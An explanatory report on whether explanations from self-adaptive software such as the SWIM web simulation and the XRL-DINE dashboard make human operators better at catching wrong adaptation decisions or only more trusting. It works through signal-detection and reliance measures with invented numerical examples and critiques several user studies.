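# Measuring whether explanations of automated adaptation improve operator oversight or only trust

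## Adaptive systems, their operators and what oversight requires

A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own structure or behaviour while it runs. A familiar example is a cloud service that rents extra machines when traffic climbs. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes less familiar ones, such as sensor networks that trade battery life against lost messages, or small drones that react to instability by steadying themselves, loitering or landing. Each choice to change something, or to leave things as they are, is an adaptation decision.

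Adaptive systems are meant to save people work, but people still supervise them. An operator monitors the running system and can veto, correct or override its decisions. Designers increasingly give the operator an explanation of why the system made a decision, in addition to the decision itself and the raw monitoring data. Experiments can test whether the explanation makes the operator better at catching wrong decisions, or only better informed and more at ease.

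### The adaptation loop and the SWIM example

Mahdavi Hezavehi divides a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does the work that users care about, such as serving web pages, and a managing system, which monitors and adjusts the managed one. The reference design for the managing system dates from the early 2000s and is called MAPE-K, after its parts. It is a loop that monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses whether anything needs to change, plans the best available change and executes it. The K stands for the knowledge that all four functions share, a set of models describing the system, its environment and its goals.

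Engineers can write the rules for analysis and planning by hand. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) examines systems in which reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) handles those two steps instead. The learned knowledge is stored in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read it, which strengthens the case for explanations.

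SWIM, a simulated web application, is a concrete example of this loop. In *SWIM*, Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan present it as a substitute for real servers, which are costly to deploy and never reproduce quite the same conditions twice. It simulates 18 hours of traffic, about 29 million requests to a 60-server cluster, in five minutes on a laptop. Researchers still use it to compare adaptation methods. *POLARIS* (2025) connects it to a language model that chooses the adaptations, and *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026) tests a predictive controller on it.

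In SWIM, a load balancer spreads requests over web servers, which fetch data from a database and return pages. The managing system can add or remove servers, and it can adjust a "dimmer", a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of responses with optional content. *Comparing Model-Based Predictive Approaches to Self-Adaptation* (Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an auction site, where product details are mandatory and recommendations of related products are optional. Optional content earns money but uses computing time. A change to the dimmer takes effect at once, while a new server has to boot first, which takes 60 seconds in the *POLARIS* set-up.

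The goals pull against each other. Metzger and colleagues score each moment with a weighted sum:

reward = 4 × satisfaction + 2 × revenue + 1 × cost

Satisfaction drops from 0.5 to −0.5 as the average response time rises from 0.02 to 1 second, then falls more slowly. Revenue grows with the number of requests and the share of them that get optional content. The cost term is negative and proportional to the number of servers running. Any change also incurs a penalty of 0.1, to discourage unnecessary changes. People choose the weights, and a business that depends on its recommendations might want different ones.

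Moreno, Papadopoulos and colleagues describe one way a managing system can make a wrong decision. When traffic is so heavy that no configuration can meet the response-time limit, their scoring gives every option the same penalty for slowness. The system can then choose the cheapest option and remove servers from a site that is already overloaded, which makes the backlog grow faster and recovery harder. The researchers anticipated this and added an exception.

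Other errors are harder to rule out in advance. A brief spike in traffic can trigger new servers that finish booting after the spike has passed. The traffic may also be hostile. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) uses the scenario of an adaptive news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, a flood of junk requests meant to overwhelm it. Adding servers to handle the attacker's requests would waste money.

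### Approving each decision or watching and stepping in

How much an operator can do about any of this depends on their place in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two positions by the operator's causal role. When an operator is "in the loop", no decision takes effect without their contribution. When an operator is "on the loop", decisions take effect by default, but the operator can prevent, change or override them. In SWIM, an operator in the loop would have to approve a new server before it started, while an operator on the loop would have perhaps a minute to cancel the server as it booted. An inattentive operator therefore delays good decisions in the first case and lets bad ones through in the second.

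Baum and Laux argue that requiring human approval is often no safer than having a person monitor the system, because someone who clicks "approve" on everything meets the formal requirement and checks nothing. They reserve the word "overseer" for a person who is prepared for the job and in a position to intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. Monitoring is also difficult, because it demands steady vigilance from someone who is not otherwise engaged in the process and gets little practice at intervening.

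### What an overseer has to do, and needs

In both arrangements, the operator has to notice that a decision deserves attention, judge whether it is wrong, choose a remedy, and act before the damage is done. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe nearly the same sequence as a control loop: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, then monitor again to see what the intervention did.

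Their framework also lists the conditions for the loop to work. For monitoring, the relevant cues must be available, and the person must detect them and interpret them correctly. For intervention, the person needs authority (permission to act), skill, willingness and situation awareness (a correct grasp of what is going on). People who share the duty need to coordinate. There must also be a feasible intervention, one that addresses the risk and that the person can carry out with the time and effort available.

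Explanations can help with only some of these requirements. They can supply cues and help operators interpret them, which may improve situation awareness, but they cannot grant authority or add a missing override button. If an operator sees SWIM shedding servers during an overload and knows this is wrong but lacks permission to stop it, a better explanation will not help.

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) orders remedies by the mental effort they require of the user. The simplest is to pause the automation for a while. Taking over fine-grained control by hand requires more effort, and temporarily changing data, thresholds or rules requires the most. In SWIM, these would mean freezing adaptation for ten minutes, setting the servers and the dimmer manually, or raising the response-time limit for the evening. All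 three are designed to expire, so the operator doesn't have to remember to switch back.

Choosing among them requires a diagnosis. In Herrmann's example, a self-parking car heads for the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver should know whether the car's sensors failed to detect the problem or the software misinterpreted correct data. In SWIM, a broken response-time sensor and a bad weighting of goals could produce the same odd decision, but they need different repairs.

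The current text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

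### One explanation, step by step

Metzger and colleagues describe a run of SWIM in which requests surged. Over a few time steps, the managing system cut the servers from ten to eight and the dimmer from 0.1 to zero, so the site served no optional content. This traded revenue for faster pages and lower running costs.

Their explanation tool, XRL-DINE, splits the reward by goal. Three separate learners estimate the value of every action, one for satisfaction, one for revenue and one for cost. The managing system adds the three estimates and takes the action with the highest total. If one learner rates a different action highest, and its estimates differ by more than a set threshold, the tool flags the decision and fills in a sentence template. For the dimmer decision, the sentence would be roughly: to reach the revenue goal I should actually add a server, but it is more important at the moment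 to lower the dimmer, for the sake of user satisfaction.

The decision was not obviously wrong. Metzger and colleagues list three reasonable responses to the surge: paying for more servers, dropping the optional content, or doing nothing and letting pages slow down. The right one depends on the business's priorities that day, which the operator may know when the software has no data on them.

The flag helps operators notice decisions where goals conflicted, even before they read the accompanying sentence. This only works if the flag rate is set sensibly. In tests over 62,000 time steps, Metzger and colleagues could tune the rate from close to zero to 100 per cent, and flagging every decision would not single any out. No flag appears when all three learners agree on a wrong decision.

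Explanations could help operators most when they judge the system's decisions, but this is also where explanations can cause the most trouble. An operator who knows that a big sale starts at noon can read that the system gave revenue lower priority and recognise the mistake. But a tool of this kind can explain a terrible decision just as fluently. For the overloaded site discussed earlier, it could write, "No configuration meets the response-time limit, so I chose the cheapest." That would describe the computation accurately and sound reasonable, even though the decision made things worse. Operators will accept the explanation if they only ask whether it sounds reasonable, but not if they compare it with the growing backlog. If a sensor is faulty, an explanation that draws on its readings will contain the same error.

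The sentence gives the operator one possible remedy, adding a server, which saves some searching. But that remedy comes from the software's own short list of actions, which doesn't include blocking an attacker's traffic.

Explanations also take time to generate. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, timed four methods of generating "what if" explanations for a simulated bike-sharing system. One took under a millisecond per explanation, after about 16 hours of preparation, but only 82 per cent of its scenarios were plausible (an implausible one might, for example, put more bikes at a station than it can hold). The other three produced only plausible scenarios, and took about 35, 71 and 191 seconds on average. SWIM takes 60 seconds to boot a new server, so at those speeds two of the four methods would deliver their explanations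 after the server was running, though the comparison is loose because the systems differ.

*Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) weighs the benefits of explaining against the delay and the chance that the human makes a bad judgement. It uses probabilistic reasoning to work out when an explanation should improve the overall result. This approach is sensible, but it needs an estimate of how much an explanation improves the operator's decisions, and a reliable estimate has to come from studies of people.

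### Trust, comprehension, reliance and intervention quality

Those studies can measure quite different things. Asking operators how dependable SWIM seems measures trust, which is an attitude. Asking them why the dimmer went to zero measures comprehension. Observing whether they let the decision stand measures reliance, which is a behaviour. Accepting a wrong decision is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Intervention quality is more demanding than any of these because it depends on whether operators step in when needed, in time, and with an action that improves the outcome.

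An operator can easily trust and understand an adaptive system without overseeing it well. For example, during a denial-of-service attack, an operator might read that the site dropped its recommendations to keep pages fast, repeat that reason perfectly, think well of the system and leave the decision alone. Trust and comprehension would both be high, but the attack would continue unaddressed. A sceptic who vetoes every change would block all the wrong ones but also all the right ones, so a count of caught errors alone is weak evidence of good oversight.

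Designers tend to hope that explanations will improve understanding, trust, decisions and outcomes together, because each plausibly leads to the next. People who understand a system should trust it about as far as it deserves, so they should accept its good decisions and reject its bad ones, and outcomes should improve. Gajcin and colleagues expect explanations to foster trust, help with verification and support collaboration. The research roadmap *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) connects transparency with understanding and "thereby enhancing trust", but covers human correction of system errors separately, under collaboration. The hoped-for benefit can also change within one line of work. In *Explanation for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) suggested that explanation can help operators calibrate their confidence. Two years later, Adepu and colleagues instead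 raised the stronger possibility that explanation may improve the operator's ability to intervene and override.

Any step in this chain can fail. An operator can know which goal the system prioritized without knowing whether that was the right choice. More trust is useful only when operators had too little. Herrmann warns equally about under-trust, which burdens people with needless checking, and over-trust, which endangers equipment and lives. Gaube and colleagues interpret earlier experiments as showing that explainability and transparency do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention.

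## Measures that separate better judgement from greater acceptance

Researchers can measure whether explanations help in many ways, and their choice of measure largely determines which benefits they can find. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, selected from 729 search results because each had some behavioural measure of whether people relied on advice when they should have. Even among these experiments, the review found little agreement on what to measure. The review excluded studies that recorded only trust, or only how often people followed the AI, so practice in the wider field is probably worse.

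### Questionnaires and comprehension tests

A trust scale is a set of statements that participants rate, often from 1 to 7. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used four, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." Their participants answered the four consistently, so the scale measured something stable. But it measured their opinion of the system as a whole, whereas an operator has to judge one adaptation at a time. A rise in the average from 4 to 5 also doesn't show whether operators had trusted the system too little before or already trusted it enough.

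*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust questionnaire scores and how often people followed the AI's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. It also reports that people who made more use of the AI's explanations gave it higher scores, while people who made more use of the underlying evidence gave it lower ones. If operators behave similarly, a display that sends them to the raw monitoring data could lower trust scores while improving their checking.

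The Technology Acceptance Model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, predicts whether people will take up a tool from two ratings, how useful they think it is and how easy to use. These ratings are helpful when buying software, but they have little bearing on oversight, since an operator on shift usually has no say in whether the adaptive system runs. The word "acceptance" is also confusing here, because accepting a tool as part of one's work is quite different from accepting its decision to shut down two servers.

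Explanation-satisfaction scales are narrower. Participants rate whether an explanation was clear, complete, detailed enough and useful for their goals. Some versions include a statement that the explanation helps the person judge when to trust the system and when not to. Operators need an ability very close to this, but participants are rating it in themselves. Someone who has just made a bad decision because of a fluent explanation will probably still rate that explanation highly.

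Comprehension questions are an improvement because they have right answers, but they vary a lot in how much understanding they require. An operator of SWIM can explain why the dimmer went to zero by repeating the sentence on the screen. Predicting what the system will do if traffic doubles requires understanding its priorities. Naming a situation in which it will go wrong is harder still, and much closer to the operator's job. Readers can also confidently draw conclusions that a simple explanation didn't contain, so a good test includes questions that the explanation doesn't answer. Many researchers instead ask people how well they think they understood. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, "understanding" is a self-rating, and four of the 22 studies collected it.

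### Agreement and accuracy

Behavioural measures avoid the problem of self-assessment, but the simplest ones don't separate good judgement from compliance. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in eight of the 22 studies and point out that neither accounts for whether the system was right.

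Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, was the most common measure, used in 16 studies. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on how often the system is right. If 80 of every 100 adaptations are right, an operator who approves everything without looking scores 80 per cent. An operator who catches most of the errors but also vetoes a fair number of good decisions can easily score less. Accuracy therefore rewards rubber-stamping when the system is usually right, as any system worth deploying normally is.

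### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s, separates better judgement from greater acceptance by splitting performance into two numbers. In this theory, each adaptation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right adaptations look sounder on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap because some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The operator accepts any adaptation that looks sounder than some threshold.

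Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which need only two observed rates. For an operator these are H, the hit rate (the share of right decisions accepted), and F, the share of wrong decisions accepted:

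d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The correct rejection rate is 1 − F. An operator with a d′ of zero accepts wrong decisions at the same rate as right ones and so contributes no judgement. The operator leans towards acceptance when c is negative and towards rejection when c is positive.

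The sign of c depends on what the researcher treats as the signal. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. If the hit is catching an error rather than accepting a correct output, d′ stays the same but c changes sign, so a positive value means a leaning towards acceptance. Anyone comparing c across studies therefore has to check what each study counts as the signal.

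The formulas give no finite value when an operator rejects every wrong decision, because F is then zero and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix is to replace zero errors with half an error, so with 20 wrong decisions F becomes 0.5/20, or 0.025. The formulas also assume that the two groups of impressions are equally spread out, which may not be true.

An operator on the loop lets a decision stand by staying silent, so F counts an operator who studied a bad decision and agreed with it the same as one who was looking at another screen. Both measures also record only whether the operator accepted or rejected a decision. A veto that arrives after the damage is done therefore still counts as a correct rejection unless the experimenter scores timing separately.

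### A worked example

In this invented example, an adaptive system makes 100 adaptations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. An operator reviews them all without explanations, then reviews a comparable batch with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right adaptations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 74 |
| Wrong adaptations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 9 |
| Needless vetoes | 20 | 6 |
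| Wrong adaptations let through | 8 | 11 |
| Agreement with the system | 68% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 83% |
| H | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| d′ | 0.93 | 1.31 |
| c | −0.21 | −0.78 |

For the batch without explanations, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 0.93 and a c of −0.21. The same steps with 0.925 and 0.55 give a d′ of 1.31 and a c of −0.78.

The operator now lets through 11 wrong adaptations, up from 8, even though d′ has risen, which means the operator has become better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. Most evaluations would still count this result as a success, because accuracy is up by 11 points. The operator also agrees with the system far more often and would very likely report more trust in it.

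How much that matters depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless veto, the total harm is 20 + (8 × 10) = 100 without explanations and 6 + (11 × 10) = 116 with them. With explanations, the operator makes 14 fewer needless vetoes but misses 3 more errors, which reduces total harm only if a missed error does less than about 4.7 times as much harm as a needless veto (14 divided by 3).

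The harm comes entirely from the change in bias. If the operator had gained the same sensitivity but kept the old c of −0.21, they would have made about 15 needless vetoes and missed between six and seven errors, for a total cost of about 81. The explanations made the operator both more discerning and more accepting, and the harm from greater acceptance outweighed the benefit of better discernment.

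A ten-to-one penalty ratio is harsh. Under it, an operator who vetoed all 100 adaptations would incur a total penalty of only 80, which suggests switching the system off. But the problem remains at five to one, where the total penalty still rises slightly with explanations, from 60 to 61, and vetoing everything would be the worst of the three options at 80.

No single value of c is best in every setting. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out the standard result that the best threshold depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome and on how common errors are. In the invented example, with a d′ of 1.31 and costs at ten to one, total cost is lowest at a c of about +0.7. An operator using that threshold would veto roughly half the right decisions and let through about two wrong ones. The total cost would be about 59, but accuracy would be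 only 57 per cent, so the operator with the lowest total cost would score worst on accuracy, the most popular measure.

Accuracy, trust and even sensitivity can therefore all improve while protection against errors gets worse. Some experiments with people supervising unmanned vehicles have found this pattern. Detecting it requires reporting H and F separately and specifying how serious each kind of error is.

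### When greater acceptance is a real gain

A shift towards acceptance is not always bad. A second invented operator, who is suspicious, faces the same mix of 80 right adaptations and 20 wrong ones. At first, this operator accepts only 40 of the right ones and rejects 16 of the wrong ones. After some weeks with explanations, the operator accepts 54 of the right ones and rejects 13 of the wrong ones, so correct decisions rise from 56 to 67 out of 100.

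Sensitivity is unchanged, with d′ at 0.84 both times. Only the bias has changed, with c falling from 0.42 to −0.03, so the operator is no better at spotting errors and simply trusts the system more. But needless vetoes have dropped from 40 to 26, while missed errors have risen from 4 to 7. If a missed error counts twice as much as a needless veto, the weighted total falls from 48 to 40, so this operator did need to trust the system more.

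As in the earlier example, there are 14 fewer needless vetoes and 3 more missed errors, but d′ rose there and stayed flat here. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which in SWIM varies from one decision to the next. Wrongly adding a server wastes a little money, while wrongly vetoing one during a surge slows pages for every visitor. An operator should therefore lean towards accepting a decision to add servers during a surge, and be more suspicious of a decision to remove them from a struggling site.

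People are often too reluctant to accept good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and the likelihood of rearrest. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer in only 34 per cent of cases. When they disagreed with one that was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80 per cent. That amounts to roughly 14 errors from rejecting good advice and fewer than 3 from accepting bad advice in every 100 cases.

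The participants judged individual cases rather than monitoring a running system as operators do, and missing an error may have less serious consequences in their tasks than in a control room. Still, the results are evidence that underreliance can also be a problem. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were both too reluctant to use the advice and too poor at telling good advice from bad. In their model, leaning towards acceptance improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person.

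Four of the datasets also had versions in which the AI explained itself, 16 in all, with about 50,000 more decisions. Explanations had no clear overall pattern of effects on sensitivity (d′) or bias (c), although one might expect them to raise d′ and lower c. Nobody can therefore safely assume that adding an explanation will move either measure in a particular direction, so its effect has to be measured each time.

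### Comparing the first judgement with the final one

H and F have a limitation of their own. If an operator was already about to add a server and the system proposes the same thing, accepting the proposal says nothing about how the operator uses the system's decisions. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by having people decide twice, once on their own and once after seeing the advice. They then keep only the cases in which the first judgement and the advice differed, and calculate two ratios:

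- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stuck to the original answer.

A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues tried them on 200 people recruited online, who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it most. The researchers chose 16 reviews, eight that the AI had classified correctly and eight that it had classified incorrectly.

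With explanations, RAIR rose from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so the questionnaire scores did not reflect any change in people's behaviour.

Schemmer and colleagues seem too generous in taking the high RSR as a sign that participants were good at telling when the advice was wrong. The group without explanations kept its own answer in 72 per cent of the cases where the advice was wrong, but also in 70 per cent of the cases where it was right. Putting those averages into the signal detection formulas gives a d′ of about 0.04, which means these participants barely distinguished right advice from wrong and mostly just kept their own answers. For the group with explanations, d′ is about 0.23. That may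 be a small real improvement, though a calculation from group averages is only a rough guide.

A more direct test is whether explanations increase acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that included this test. The AI drew on several kinds of input and gave either one combined piece of advice or separate advice for each kind. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and by 3.8 points with separate advice. But their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent). An appropriate-reliance score can therefore rise without evidence of better judgement, because a general increase in acceptance will raise it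 if the advice is right often enough.

An explanation style can also score well on RAIR but poorly on RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that listed the important features, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. Anyone who looked only at RAIR would recommend the examples and miss that people had become easier to mislead.

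Of the 22 studies in the review, Raees and Papangelis count ten that look only at whether the final decision follows right advice and rejects wrong advice, and ten that use the first judgement, as Schemmer and colleagues do. The other two classify every combination of first judgement, advice and final decision by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful. Raees and Papangelis list neither d′ nor c as a measure.

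The approaches can classify the same event differently. Suppose that an operator would have removed two servers, the system proposes removing two servers, and the proposal is wrong. If the operator accepts, researchers who look only at the final decision record overreliance. Those who follow Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case, because the system didn't change the operator's mind. That is reasonable in a study of influence, but it removes important cases from a study of oversight, since an operator who makes the same mistakes as the system offers no protection against them. RAIR and RSR are best treated as a supplement to H and F, which cover every decision.

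Asking for a first judgement also changes the task. Twenty of the 22 studies had people decide in two or more steps. An operator on the loop normally sees a decision as it takes effect and has no reason to form an independent view beforehand. Requiring one takes time and may well make people think harder than they otherwise would. Results from two-step experiments could therefore overstate how well operators judge when they are not asked for a first judgement.

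### Why formal models can't settle the question

Models that calculate when a self-adaptive system should explain itself depend on an estimate of how much explanations help the operator. Li, Adepu and colleagues describe each explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its cost, and Li and colleagues do much the same in their model of the news website.

In both models, the modeller chooses how much the operator improves. The calculation can show how large the improvement must be to justify the delay, but it is not evidence that real operators improve that much, or at all.

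A rule for deciding when to explain can also give different results depending on whether it uses overall accuracy or H and F separately. A simple rule might recommend an explanation whenever the gain in the operator's accuracy, multiplied by the value of a correct judgement, exceeds the harm from the delay. With the accuracy figures from the first worked example, 72 and 83 per cent, this rule would recommend explaining if the delay did little harm. With H and F entered separately, and a missed error counted as ten times as bad as a needless veto, it would recommend against explaining even if the delay did no harm.

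## User studies of explanations in self-adaptive software

Very few studies have measured how explanations affect people who work with self-adaptive software. The most detailed is the evaluation of XRL-DINE, the tool that splits SWIM's reward by goal and writes a sentence when the goals conflict. Metzger and colleagues ran the evaluation online in January and February 2023. They tested comprehension with some care but not whether participants could catch a bad decision.

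### What the XRL-DINE dashboard shows

The dashboard shows a period of the system's history on one timeline. Part of the timeline is ordinary monitoring data, with a line graph of measurements such as traffic and response time and a record of the action the system chose at each step, including "No Adaptation" when it made no change.

The remaining elements are explanations. One chart plots the reward for each goal separately (user satisfaction, revenue and running costs) and marks where a goal's prospects reached a peak or a trough. Coloured marks labelled "uncertain actions" flag conflicts between goals, and the colour shows which goal favoured a different action. When the user selects a step, a bar chart shows how much each goal contributed to the rating of every available action.

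The bar chart can show information that a log cannot. At one step in the scenario, the system left the servers and the dimmer unchanged, although the learner for revenue rated adding a server higher. The bars showed that adding a server came a close second. User satisfaction influenced the choice most, but it would not have been enough without the small contribution from running costs. An engineer who disagrees with the decision therefore has a good idea which weight to change.

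The label "uncertain" is misleading because it suggests an estimate of the chance that the decision is wrong, when it only records that the goals conflict.

### Eight questions about 21 time steps

Metzger and colleagues asked participants to play a software engineer who wants to understand a learned controller. Participants read an introduction to SWIM and the dashboard, and answered control questions about what they had read. They then used the live dashboard to answer eight single-choice questions about 21 time steps. They never saw the reward formula, because it would have revealed the weights they were supposed to work out from the dashboard.

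The questions covered three topics:

- Why the system was in a particular state. Participants had to distinguish steps at which it changed something from steps at which it chose to do nothing. They got 80 per cent right.
- Why the system chose one action over another at a given step, and how certain it was. They got 72 per cent right.
- Which goal the system was mainly pursuing, and which goals the alternatives would have served. They got 77 per cent right.

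Of the 54 people who finished, 82 per cent were students or researchers and 11 per cent, about six people, worked in industry. More than half were in their twenties. Metzger and colleagues argue that simplified tasks don't require experts. That is reasonable for reading a dashboard but would be harder to defend for judging decisions, where an operator draws on knowledge of normal traffic and current business priorities. They found no significant difference in performance by degree or job, but with so few people from industry, only a very large difference would have shown up.

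Participants answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly, against an expected 21 per cent for random guessing, and a third of them got all eight right. More than 90 per cent answered the two easiest questions correctly, while the three hardest had success rates between 61 and 65 per cent. Two of those three were about why the system had preferred one action to another, which is the closest the questionnaire comes to what an operator has to work out before vetoing a decision.

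Only 22 of the 54 answered all the control questions correctly. They scored 82 per cent on the main questions, which implies about 71 per cent for the other 32. That gap is surprisingly small, given that the 32 had got something wrong about the system's goals, its actions or the dashboard. People could probably answer many of the questions by finding and reading the right chart, without understanding much about how the system works. The analysis excludes another 23 people who started the questionnaire but didn't finish it. If people who found the dashboard confusing were more likely to give up, the overall score of 76 per cent is too high.

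Metzger and colleagues make a slip in interpreting their speed results. They define efficiency as the number of correct answers per minute and report an average of 0.67, which they describe as about two thirds of a minute per correct task. But 0.67 correct answers per minute is about one and a half minutes per correct answer (1 divided by 0.67).

The difference matters because an operator on the loop has about a minute to cancel a new server. An operator who takes 40 seconds rather than 90 to understand why the system is adding it can still step in. The comparison is rough because the study's times included reading an unfamiliar question, and a practised operator would be faster.

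Participants then rated the dashboard using questions from the Technology Acceptance Model. On usefulness, 64 per cent of the ratings were favourable and 15 per cent unfavourable. On ease of use, 53 per cent were favourable and 28 per cent unfavourable, and almost a third of participants expected trouble learning to operate the dashboard. The statement that XRL-DINE "would make it easier to do my job" had the most favourable ratings, at 72 per cent, but 45 per cent of the participants were students, so it is unclear what job many of them were rating it for.

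### The argument against a control group

Metzger and colleagues gave every participant in their 2023 study the XRL-DINE tool. They decided against a comparison group because people without the tool could realistically have solved the tasks only by guessing. They wrote that comparing the two groups "would only measure the degree of unfairness".

But the degree of unfairness is the size of the tool's benefit, which readers of the study want to know. A trial that withholds a drug from half its patients also puts them at a disadvantage, and it works by measuring how large that disadvantage is.

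The argument has some force for particular questions. Nobody can say which goal an alternative action would have served without seeing the ratings split by goal, so that question automatically favours the group with the tool. But this advantage comes from the choice of question. Researchers could instead ask participants whether the system should have added a server at a certain step. People who saw only the traffic, the response times and the number of servers could answer that too, and some might answer it better than people whose attention is on the coloured bars.

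Guessing is also much too low a baseline, because operators always have some data about the website they supervise. A fair comparison group would get the same dashboard, with the measurements and the list of actions but without the explanations. That group could surely answer some of the eight questions. For example, they could distinguish a change from a "No Adaptation" step using only the list of actions.

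The explanations would account for 36 of the 76 points if the comparison group scored 40 per cent, but only six if it scored 70. The 2023 results are compatible with either. Metzger and colleagues asked participants after each question which parts of the dashboard they had used. Their answers may hint at how much the explanations helped, but participants could have used a chart without needing it.

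For the journal version of the study, published in September 2024, Metzger and colleagues split 73 software engineers into a group with XRL-DINE and a group without it. They also measured how confident participants were in their answers. The confidence measure is a valuable addition because an explanation that makes people surer of wrong answers could do real damage in a control room. But the study still measured performance by asking participants how the system makes its decisions, so any difference in performance between the groups would be a difference in comprehension.

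### No wrong decisions to catch

None of the eight questions in the 2023 study asked whether an adaptation was wrong, or what to do about it. The researchers hadn't planted a fault in the scenario, and participants couldn't veto or change anything. The results therefore contain no hit rate or correct rejection rate from which to calculate sensitivity or response bias.

Metzger and colleagues recommend XRL-DINE for debugging. In their account, an engineer looks at how the system handled a surge in traffic, decides that it gave up too much revenue, and adjusts the reward function. The engineer has to understand the decision, judge it and fix its cause, so it is a little odd that the study tested only understanding.

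Participants also had no basis for judging, because they knew the system's goals but were not told how much each should count. If they had been told that revenue came first that day, the same 21 time steps would have tested their judgement.

Someone who scores 76 per cent on comprehension may well be better than someone who scores 40 per cent at spotting an error in how the system weighted its goals. Knowing how the system ranked its goals helps much less in spotting a broken sensor or a hostile flood of requests, because those problems don't come from the ranking.

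### Smaller evaluations

Other tools for explaining adaptation have been tested far less with people. In *History-aware explanations*, Parra-Ullauri, Garcia-Dominguez and colleagues (2022) added a layer to the MAPE-K loop that stores the system's past behaviour and the reasons for its decisions. The layer uses a temporal graph database, which records how things and the links between them change over time. Users can ask how the system reached its current state and act on the answer through "effectors", controls that steer the system's later decisions.

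This design is more relevant to oversight than XRL-DINE because its effectors let the operator act on an explanation. An experimenter could measure whether people with access to the history steer the system better than people without it. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues instead applied the approach to a network management case and had one expert on self-adaptive systems validate it. An expert can notice missing features and confusing wording, but one person's opinion isn't enough to estimate how often operators would steer the network in the wrong direction.

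Wohlrab and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology worked on an earlier stage of the problem, when people tell a self-adaptive system what they want. People often do this by setting weights, as in SWIM's reward formula, with little idea how the weights will affect the system's plans. The tool in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems* (2023) sorts many possible plans into groups of similar ones and builds a decision tree that shows which choices distinguish the groups. A user can then see, for instance, that a small change in the weight on cost would produce a quite different kind of plan.

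This could prevent wrong decisions rather than catch them, which is arguably better. Wohlrab and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two systems and considered how it might apply to 24 others. They measured the trade-off between simplifying the summary and preserving the variation among plans. This is a sensible check on a summary, but it involves no users. A summary can also preserve most of the variation and still omit the one rare plan an operator most needs to know about.

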